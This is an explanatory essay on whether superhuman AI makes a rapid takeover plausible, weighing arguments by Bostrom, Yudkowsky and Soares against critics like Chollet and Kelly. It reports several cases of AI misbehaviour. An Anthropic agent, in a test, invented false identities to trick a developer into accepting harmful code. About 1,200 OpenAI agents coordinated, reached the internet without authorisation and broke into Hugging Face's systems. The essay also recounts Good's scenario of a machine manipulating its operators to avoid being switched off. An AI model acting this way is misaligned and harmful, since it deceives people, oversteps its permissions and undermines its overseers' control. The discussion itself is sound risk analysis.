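# Whether superhuman intelligence makes a rapid AI takeover plausible

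## Why intelligence is compared with strength and speed

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity against its will. Some researchers think that machines much better than humans at thinking could cause a rapid takeover, meaning one that happens too quickly for people to respond. One reason for doubt is that older machines, such as cranes and cars, already surpass people in strength and speed but have never threatened human control of the world. People build and steer these machines, whose superiority has only made their owners more powerful. The same might be true of machines that outthink people.

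*GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, develops this doubt by comparing intelligence with strength. The strength athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. The essay's author is far weaker but, with a forklift, is stronger than Liashchuk, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of driver and machine together. Intelligence might work the same way. Most of the computing that goes into a language model such as GPT is used for one task, continuing a text from its beginning. On this view, the result is a general problem-solver that has no goals of its own and adds to the intelligence of whoever uses it.

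The author concedes that the driver may also be an AI. A little extra training or a suitable prompt can turn the same model into an agent, a system that pursues goals by taking actions. The metaphor then supports a weaker conclusion, that many competing agents are more likely than a single dominant one if most of an agent's intelligence comes from a model that anyone can hire, like a forklift. The author does not claim that this would be safer. The essay dates from May 2023, before AI agents came into wide use, and a single system now often acts as both driver and forklift.

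People who worry about takeover also use this comparison. AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of advanced AI, notes that skyscrapers are larger than people, bulldozers stronger and airplanes faster, and predicts that machines will surpass people at general problem-solving too. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody, offers at least seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The parody works well against the claim that superhuman intelligence is impossible in principle. It doesn't answer the objection about cranes, because very large machines do exist and aren't in charge of anything. People who believe in a rapid takeover still need to explain why intelligence differs from size, strength and speed.

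### The argument in five premises

The case for a rapid takeover rests on these claims:

1. Intelligence can produce other capacities, strength and speed among them.
2. The human level of intelligence is not a ceiling, and machines can go far above it.
3. AI can speed up its own improvement.
4. A large enough lead in intelligence gives control over the world.
5. The aims of the systems in the lead conflict with ours.

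A takeover might still happen without the third premise, but only slowly. Without the fourth, humans could live alongside minds far better than their own and still be in charge of them.

The comparison with cranes is supposed to fail at the first premise. A crane cannot design a car, but people, who are neither very strong nor very fast, designed both. Intelligence in this argument means the ability to predict and to find ways of reaching goals across many kinds of problem. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defined it similarly in his 2008 dissertation, quoted in Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known defenders of the whole argument, describe it as predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence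 as Prediction and Steering*, a companion page to their 2025 book, compares the word "intelligence" with "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but both count as engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. By that standard, a machine need not work like a brain to be intelligent. Another companion page, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, illustrates the range of problems people can solve with skyscrapers and moon rockets. Our distant ancestors built neither, so our genes cannot contain the skill, yet people learned to build both. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal measure of this generality and find the lack unsatisfying.

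Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes the book for building its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit. If being intelligent just means steering the world well, then a more intelligent machine steers the world better by definition, and the fourth premise follows without further argument.

Intelligence should be distinguished from capability and power. Capability is what a system can do on a given kind of task with the tools it has. Power is the ability to change the world against the wishes of others. It depends on resources and position as well as capability, which is why a chess program with superhuman capability at chess has no power, while a mediocre general with a loyal army has a good deal. If the terms are kept separate, whether intelligence turns into power is an empirical question.

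A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the second premise amounts to the claim that one can exist. AISafety.info gives several reasons to believe it. Evolution could not plan ahead, and humans are just the first generally intelligent design that worked. The birth canal limits the size of a human head, but an AI can fill a warehouse. Anyone with the right files can copy or edit an AI, and nobody can yet do anything comparable with a brain. Signals in a computer also travel up to millions of times faster than signals in a brain, so a machine could do the same thinking in a millionth of the time, but only if it had a million times the computing power per second.

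Speed alone may also be a less interesting advantage than a different kind of mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that is more than a faster human mind. He asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years. He expected the two kinds to differ profoundly, though he found it hard to say what the strong kind would be like.

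The words "nearly all" in the definition of superintelligence also matter, because even a long list of superhuman performances does not automatically amount to superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper that doubts whether one scale can rank both human and machine minds, warns against reading too much into any single result. A system may make odd errors and still have outstanding general intelligence, and a superb IQ test score does not justify assuming broad ability elsewhere.

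The third premise has no equivalent for cranes. A better AI system may help its makers design the next one, because designing AI is itself intellectual work, whereas a stronger crane doesn't help anyone design a still stronger one. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, uses the term broadly enough to include situations where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In that sense the process has already begun, since researchers have used AI to find better training algorithms, multiply matrices more efficiently, write code for new AI systems and run experiments on them.

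An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether one can happen depends partly on how fast new ideas become harder to find, which economists' growth equations can help analyse. It also depends on compute, the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts.

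*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists reasons why a fast takeoff might be extremely dangerous. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. Each new model might be so much more capable than the last that society would lose the chance to learn from harm done by moderately capable ones. The gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind would widen, and a single AI with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. Most of these are reasons to expect a large or badly supervised lead, but the fourth premise also requires a way to turn that lead into control.

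Vinge tried to explain part of the route to a takeover with a thought experiment. A prisoner is confined to a house with limited data access to the outside, and his jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Vinge had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's own time, he would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to his release. This is fairly persuasive about escaping from the house, but it gives much less reason to think the prisoner could go on to run the country. In a blunter objection quoted in Scientific American, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. The statistician I. J. Good had already written a reply in 1970, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The machine could recommend who its operators should be, suggest paying them well, pick older men with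 no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good's scenario makes the off switch less comforting, but it also requires people to follow the machine's advice for years.

The fifth premise is that AI's aims conflict with humanity's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, divides the risk of AI takeover into two parts: advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity, and it might be able to overpower humanity. Many people reject the first part, which is the fifth premise. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that stories of AI domination project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay on Scientific American's former blog network, argues that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate. Yudkowsky and Soares think the opposite, that losing control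 of superhuman AI is the default outcome. The dispute about strength and speed concerns the other four premises, since a crane would not take over the world even if it were hostile to people. The fifth can therefore stand here for the sake of argument.

### From Turing to the debate of 2026

People were making parts of this argument when computers could do very little. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion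 would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that people would never need to invent anything after this "first ultraintelligent machine", as long as it was obedient enough to explain how they could stay in charge of it. Good thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it was not. Vinge, who quoted the passage at length in 1993, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and called the runaway progress he expected to follow "the Singularity". According to Salim's *What is AI superintelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did a great deal to spread the idea that such systems might take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the idea in its starkest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose main arguments AI Frontiers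 summarised in September 2025. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were using Vinge's word. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said the singularity was already under way, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed the world in its "foothills". Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is a less demanding definition than Vinge's, since he meant progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence.

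As of late 2026, AI systems produce original research. OpenAI's Astra model has solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. AI systems also help build their successors, although people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. They can act in the world with some independence. Axios reported that in one loosely restricted test of hacking ability, an agent built by Anthropic invented false identities and tried to trick a real software developer into accepting harmful code. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds stronger successors with minimal human guidance, has not happened.

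### Three positions

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bostrom before them, hold that intelligence is unlike the other abilities machines can have because it is the one that put humans, rather than other apes, in charge. They conclude that a fast takeoff could end in a takeover. A second camp holds that intelligence is bounded and is only one of many inputs to power. It includes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, and the writer Kevin Kelly, who disputed in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is a single dimension. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano expect AI to change the world enormously, but more gradually and across many systems and owners. The forklift essay comes close to this view.

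These camps overlap, partly because someone can accept either the third or the fourth premise without the other. Although its report talks of singularity, Axios adds that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life. Companies would have to redesign how they work, governments would have to acquire expertise, and workers would have to decide when to trust systems that change faster than anyone can evaluate them. Someone who accepts this can believe in Good's explosion and still doubt that it would end in a rapid takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence need not wait for companies, governments or workers to adapt.

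## The case that intelligence is the exception

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that greater intelligence improves other capacities too, whereas a better crane is only better at lifting. On If Anyone Builds It, their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with two animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface, but the falcon would drown in the sea and the whale would not survive a flight. Humans have used metal machines to fly faster than the falcon and go deeper than the whale.

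Generality of this kind comes in degrees. The chess computer Deep Blue could not even play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, the program that overtook humans at the board game Go, also worked well on chess and Atari video games, but they could not handle an everyday errand such as buying milk. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. They imagine two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises a route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town, avoid traffic and perhaps design the streets of another town.

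People can live comfortably with a machine that beats them at one thing. Deep Blue beat people at chess, but they lost no power to it outside the game. A machine that learned better than people do would be harder to live with, because it could in time overtake them at whatever they relied on instead, such as engineering, military strategy or persuasion.

Some critics answer that human success depends on other traits, such as determination or courage. AISafety.info replies that the processes that make AI systems more intelligent could also make them more determined and courageous. That's a fair reply, but Reason's complaint about definitions applies again, because "intelligence" now covers every mental trait that helps with getting things done. The engineer who designed the crane also needed steel, a workshop and other people's labour, which intelligence doesn't provide even under that broad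 definition.

### The ape comparison

Defenders of the argument cite human evolution as evidence that a lead in intelligence can end in control. The human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species have very similar genes. Yet the fate of the other apes now depends more on people than on the apes themselves. In the extract from *Superintelligence* that makes up AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom argues that small changes in brain volume and wiring had enormous consequences, so the far larger changes possible in machines will probably have even larger ones. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made the same comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that giving AI systems a brain ten times bigger would be like going from chimps to humans and then making that jump again.

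The arithmetic is about right, since two increases of three and a half times multiply to about twelve. But brain size alone can't determine intelligence. Sperm whales, as Bostrom notes, have brains five times as large as ours, and they have built nothing. Nobody knows how artificial network size translates into brain size, so a tenfold larger network need not be equivalent to a tenfold larger brain, let alone to two steps up the ladder of apes.

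A more serious objection is that our brains did not put us in charge, or at least not by themselves. People with roughly modern brains dominated very little for most of their history. The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, dates our species to about 200,000 years ago and notes a large growth in its intellectual powers over the last 50,000. He doubts that intelligence rose nearly as much. He gives most of the credit to cumulative culture, the tools, techniques and habits that each generation inherits, improves a little and passes on. Other apes have very little of it. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, points out that the height of chimpanzee culture is still fishing for termites with a twig, as it was ten thousand years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known advocate of this view. In a passage from *The Secret of Our Success*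 that DeLong quotes, he calls humans "not so impressive" when they compete with other apes in tests of problem-solving.

Levy's most vivid evidence comes from explorers. In 1846 two well-prepared British ships got stuck in the sea ice at King William Island in the Arctic, a place the local Netsilik Inuit regard as rich in resources. Every member of the expedition died. About fifty years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. In an experiment Levy also describes, researchers showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake held tines down, so that many of the sweets slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over, while the children tended to copy the bad technique. Levy thinks humans have done well by imitating what works locally, even if that means working out somewhat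 less for themselves.

These cases show fairly convincingly that no group of newcomers, however clever, could reinvent Inuit technology in a winter or two, but they are much weaker evidence that intelligence matters little. Amundsen learned things from the Netsilik in two winters that no chimpanzee would learn in a lifetime, because human and chimpanzee brains differ. The capacity for culture is itself cognitive, and in the passage that DeLong quotes, Henrich describes our abilities to learn from others as products of natural selection. Even *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that calls the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none", explains our large brains as an adaptation for absorbing more from other people. If that's right, bigger brains did matter, and much of the disagreement is about what they evolved to do.

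Unlike apes, AI systems also start by learning from the culture that humans have already accumulated. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, another online essay, observes that language models train on far more text than any person could read. Levy concedes most of this. He sees no obstacle in principle to machines acquiring culture, improving on it and starting what he calls a cultural ratchet of their own. He is optimistic because he thinks groups reason better when their members think differently, which would give AI systems a reason to keep us around. But he admits that they might simulate the variety instead. His hope seems thin in any case, since humans have not kept gorillas around for their different way of thinking.

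*Limits to Learning* has a better rejoinder. Copying brings a learner up to what others already know. The essay argues that to go further, even a very intelligent system has to try things in the real world and see them fail, and that there are no successful world takeovers to copy. A system planning one would have to collect the data by failing conspicuously. This is a strong argument against a takeover that works perfectly the first time, but a weaker one against a system that can practise the separate parts, such as hacking or persuasion, in ordinary work that nobody thinks of as rehearsal.

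Yudkowsky and Soares give a human example in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page on the book's site. The Spanish conquistadors turned a fairly small lead in science, technology and planning into dominance, with brains no different from those of the people they conquered. This example fits the cultural explanation at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's. Still, the conquest was quick, so a lead in accumulated knowledge, wherever it comes from, can turn into control within years.

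The ape comparison still shows that a seemingly small difference in genes and brain tissue eventually let one species control the others. But it gives no reason to think that control comes fast, because ours took most of 200,000 years, and it doesn't show how much extra power a given increase in intelligence brings. Anyone who uses it to argue for a *rapid* takeover must also argue that machines could build up knowledge much faster than human generations did.

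### Limits on brains that machines escape

Defenders of the argument also think the human level of intelligence is an accident of biology, and their standard example is the birth canal. An essay in Inference explains that once walking upright had fixed the dimensions of the pelvis, selection for bigger brains could only force earlier births, which is why newborn humans are so helpless. Even without this constraint, biology would not get much further. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes research suggesting that extra neurons or faster communication between them would soon run into physical limits, because neurons signal through noisy chemical exchanges, and noise, information and energy are tightly linked.

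Machines and humans have different limits. According to Bostrom's list in the AI Impacts extract, human working memory holds four or five items at a time. One estimate puts everything stored in an adult brain at about a billion bits, a couple of orders of magnitude less than a cheap smartphone held in 2014. Brains tire after a few hours and start to decay after a few decades. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, so a machine needs fewer parts to correct its own errors. Its owners can also add processors, memory and sensors for as long as they can pay for them.

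A machine may not need to be as powerful as a brain to match people's most important trait, their general intelligence. *General intelligence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that human minds have many specialised abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting other humans. A mind without them might be far more general than a chimpanzee's and still weaker overall than ours. The entry presents this as a possibility, and nobody has shown how much of the brain one could leave out.

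Shane Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit of what is possible, and it would be strange if he were wrong. But *Limits to Learning* makes a puzzling observation that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and non-human primates all seem to have stopped at roughly similar levels of intelligence, despite being on very different branches of the tree of life. The size of the birth canal can't have limited parrots and octopuses, which hatch from eggs. The essay argues that a shortage of things to learn from limits any mind, and that a bigger mind in the same position gains only a little. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, surpassed centuries of human experience at Go within days, but only because it could generate unlimited data by playing against itself.

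This does not limit machines to the human level, because a machine that reads everything, or runs millions of experiments at once, has more to learn from than any person. But freedom from the physical limits of the human brain is not enough, and an account of how far machines can go has to include where their data will come from.

### Faster components and faster thought

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans, in practice, can't do at all. Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity roughly correspond to speed and quality superintelligence, respectively.

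The argument for speed starts with hardware. Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second. A 2-gigahertz microprocessor ticks two billion times a second, which is ten million times as often. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second, while processors with optical links can communicate at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second. That is 2.5 million times as fast, or ten million times using Legg's figure of about 30 metres per second for nerve signals.

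Neurons are so slow that the brain has to do many things in parallel, and it copes badly with problems in which each step depends on the one before. A chain of neurons firing in turn can complete at most a couple of hundred steps in a second, and Bostrom thinks that anything we do in under a second uses a hundred or fewer. Slow signals also limit the brain's size. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a biological brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across. A machine with signals at the speed of light could be 1,500 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet.

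These ratios don't measure speed of thought. Bostrom has written elsewhere that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, but for several reasons it doesn't follow that a mind made of such neurons would live through a million years in one of ours.

A tick of a processor accomplishes far less than the firing of a neuron. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by supposing that the work of a single neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million spikes a second. Since they take the fastest neurons to fire about a hundred times a second, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a forecast. The thousand operations cover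 the signal a neuron sends out but not the computation that determines whether it fires, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that computation needed much more than a thousand steps in sequence.

Much depends on that guess about the neuron. Dettmers (2015) argued that neurons process information through proteins and local voltages inside the cell as well as through electrical spikes, and that a neuron can learn without firing. If so, imitating a neuron takes much more computing than its firing rate suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that most of the extra work can happen in parallel, so it would require more chips but not more time. This is a reasonable reply, but it requires a source for the extra chips.

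Speed also takes computing power. The same chips can run one very fast mind or many slower ones, so a developer can't get the full advantage of both speed and numbers at once.

Today's language models think far more slowly than the clock speed of their chips might suggest. They produce text in tokens, or short pieces of words, and each token requires a pass through the whole active part of the network. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations per token. It also assumes that people think at around 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. A language model thinking a million times faster than a person would therefore have to produce about eight million tokens a second in sequence, since each token depends on the one before it.

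Component speed is a poor guide even to the speed of human thought. According to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), our senses take in about a billion bits of information a second, while human behaviour overall runs at about ten. Neurons handle both, so the same kind of component supports rates that differ by a factor of a hundred million. The paper treats this gap as unexplained. It suggests that AI may be able to think much faster than humans do when they deliberate, but that the possible speedup has little to do with how often a neuron can fire.

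Machines will quite likely think much faster than people, and in some tasks they already do. The difference in speed depends on the system's design and on how much computing power its owner devotes to a single line of thought. The outside world would seem very slow to a fast-thinking machine, and *Superintelligence 5* mentions that the machine might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world. It would still have to wait just as long for a chemical reaction to finish.

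### Copies that share what they learn

Copying is a less exotic advantage than extreme speed, and the evidence for it is better. Training a human expert takes decades, and the expert's children have to start from nothing, whereas a developer that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies can also pool what they learn. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said at an event that MIT Sloan covered. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he explains that thousands of identical models can each process different data and calculate how their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, should change. Averaging those changes gives every copy the benefit of all the data. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

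This answers part of the cultural objection, because human culture depends on slow and lossy teaching. But Hinton's remark leaves out that the averaging happens during training and that most artificial networks do not learn during use, so a copy working for one customer does not automatically pass on what it discovers to the rest. Bostrom imagined a billion copies synchronising their databases every hour, and noted that they would all need to store memories in a standard format. Identical models meet that condition, but someone still has to decide which of a billion experiences are worth keeping.

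*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run AI copies equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

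Chan and colleagues follow a method that Epoch AI used in October 2025 to estimate OpenAI's capacity at about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI combined two ways of counting a human day's work in tokens, and compared the result with an estimate from an older method based on the computing power of the brain.

| Estimate | Computing available per day | One human's share | Equivalent workers |
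|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, from AI research tasks | 10 trillion tokens | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million |
| Epoch AI, from human thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI, from the brain's computing power | 10²⁵ operations | 10¹⁵ operations a second | about 100,000 |

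The brain-based figure is about seventy times smaller than Epoch AI's combined estimate, so the result depends heavily on the method. All the hardware figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate, it would rise from 7 million in 2025 to over 30 million a year later.

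The larger uncertainty is how useful each of these workers would be. Epoch AI counts only work on tasks that AI can already do, and warns that its figure does not mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Chan and colleagues assume that AI systems have reached expert level at AI research and need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. The second assumption could easily be wrong, because a system good enough to replace a top researcher might be larger or need to think longer about each problem. If it needed a hundred times the computing power, the number of researchers would fall from 20 million to 200,000, which is still far more than any AI company employs. The calculation also gives the researchers all the computing power that now serves OpenAI's customers, and a company that did this would lose most of its income.

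Twenty million researchers also don't necessarily do twenty million times the work of one. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who ran ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. A collective superintelligence does best on problems that can be divided into parts. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said that each of his experiments was far more complicated than the one before. Either explanation is a reason to doubt that a thousand times as many scientists would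 produce a thousand times as much science. But both explanations concern human scientists, who have to read each other's papers to find out what the others know.

Bostrom expected digital minds to avoid another problem of large groups, which is that their members want different things. He describes a "copy clan" of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. The common goal is an extra assumption, since two copies of the same chess program playing against each other will each play to win. But separate agents can cooperate. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without authorisation and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

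Quality is the hardest of Bostrom's three forms to quantify, and it may matter most. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Bostrom starts his case for quality with vision. Recognising a face takes a massive amount of computation, but it feels easier than a geometry problem because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. People have nothing comparable for engineering, programming or business strategy, so they rely on slow general reasoning. A machine with a dedicated system for one of these might see the answer to a design problem as easily as we recognise a friend. This is only suggestive evidence, since it shows what such a mind might be like but doesn't show that anyone can build one.

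Bostrom argues that a developer might not need to build a qualitatively better mind directly. His three forms of superintelligence (faster minds, large groups of minds, and qualitatively better minds) differ in the tasks they are immediately good at, but any of them could eventually create the others, so in the long run they can achieve the same things. A large workforce of AI copies that are only as capable as human experts could invent the better mind, provided that its discoveries came faster than the remaining problems grew harder.

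## The case that intelligence is bounded and only one input among many

People who doubt a rapid takeover have different views of intelligence. Some deny that it is a quantity. Others think humans already have almost as much as any mind could, or that it matters less than the tools and institutions around it. Some of these objections are stronger than others, and some are hard to reconcile with each other.

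### Whether there is a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that every mind combines many kinds of thinking. If intelligence were one quantity, he says, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by it, and they can't. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, though its mind is dim by our standards in other ways. Machines already beat us at some kinds of thinking, such as arithmetic, and will beat us at more. In Kelly's view, this makes them different from us, and the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

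Kelly adds that no design can be best at everything. A mind that does a bit of everything will lose to specialised minds at each job, and even after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But this trade-off applies only to designs of similar size and cost. A large general system can beat a small specialised one, and it can also use specialised tools, as people use calculators.

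*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that no single score is the correct measure of a system's intelligence. Suppose someone listed every type of mental task, decided how much each should count, tested a system on all of them and combined the results into one number, such as 3.56. Another method, about equally plausible, would give a very different number, and there would be no fact about which was right.

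The blogger Scott Alexander has replied that "strength" is as loose a concept as "intelligence" and is still useful. One person may have strong legs and another a strong grip, and there is no formula for combining the two, but a gorilla is still stronger than a toddler. Alexander also argues that a system ahead on every relevant ability is more intelligent, even without a single scale for measuring intelligence.

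| | Hacking | Persuasion | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best humans | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| System A | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| System B | 9 | 8 | 9 |

Whether System A is smarter than the best humans depends on how much weight persuasion gets. System B ranks above them under any positive weights, because it scores higher in every column.

So Kelly's objection works against claims about an AI with an IQ of 10,000, and against graphs that show "intelligence" growing exponentially along an axis with no units. It doesn't refute superintelligence as most writers define it, because an AI could be far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks without there being a scale of intelligence. The remaining question is which kind of system people will build. In the strange-intelligence paper, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect something like System A. They think AI will continue to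 combine superhuman and subhuman abilities because its architecture is so unlike ours, and that people will probably keep some advantages.

The prediction may well be right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A takeover requires an advantage only in the abilities that decide the contest, so a system that excelled at hacking and strategy could succeed even if it were very bad at grasping a cup. The paper also warns that a narrow idea of intelligence could lead people to miss a highly intelligent system that thinks in unfamiliar ways. Odd weaknesses would help defenders only if they could find them. They might, since researchers already have procedures for altering a picture imperceptibly so that an image classifier gets it wrong, but defenders would first need a chance to probe the system.

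### The no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, objected on different grounds in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that intelligence exists only relative to a setting. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands, eyes and a mouth. He concluded that improving the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone cannot raise a factory's output.

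Chollet supports this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. For example, suppose every sequence of three coin flips is equally likely and the first two flips are heads. The third is equally likely to be heads or tails, so no method can guess it correctly more than half the time. The same holds after a thousand heads. For every possible world in which the pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks, so whatever a method gains in one it loses in the other. Chollet concludes that intelligence is always specific to some set of problems and that general intelligence does not exist.

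Yudkowsky answered for his institute, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), that the theorem averages over all possible worlds and we live in an orderly one. In our world, a coin that has come up heads a thousand times will very probably do so again. He explains generality by comparing ways of guessing. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect for one particular coin and wrong for the rest. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

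(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule gives a one-half chance of heads before any flips and five sixths after four heads in a row. It starts with no knowledge of the coin and gets close to the true bias within a couple of hundred flips. But it only counts heads and tails, so if a coin repeats the cycle heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads for every flip, while a person spots the cycle and predicts each flip with near certainty. People are more general than Laplace's rule in any world that contains cycles, and some other mind could be more general than people.

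The theorem is therefore not a good argument against superintelligence. All these guessers would do about equally badly in a perfectly random world, but the real world isn't perfectly random. The octopus example also fails, because people have flown aircraft and walked on the Moon even though evolution didn't prepare them for either.

Chollet has better arguments than the theorem. He points out that people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world or solve all its great problems, as they should if the brain were what mattered. Yudkowsky replies that sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If a mental faculty needed ten separate parts, and each were present in half the population, only about one person in 1,024 would have all ten. Natural selection can hardly build anything complicated that way, so complicated faculties have to be nearly universal, and Einstein had much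 the same equipment as everyone else. We can then infer little from the range of human talent about what a different design could do, just as we could infer little from the cleverest chimpanzee about whether a different kind of brain could build rockets.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet removes one reason to believe that intelligence has a ceiling, so I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine remains possible. Part of Chollet's doubt still stands, because Yudkowsky doesn't show how much power such a machine would have. Within the human range, the only one anybody has observed, exceptional intelligence doesn't bring proportionally exceptional power.

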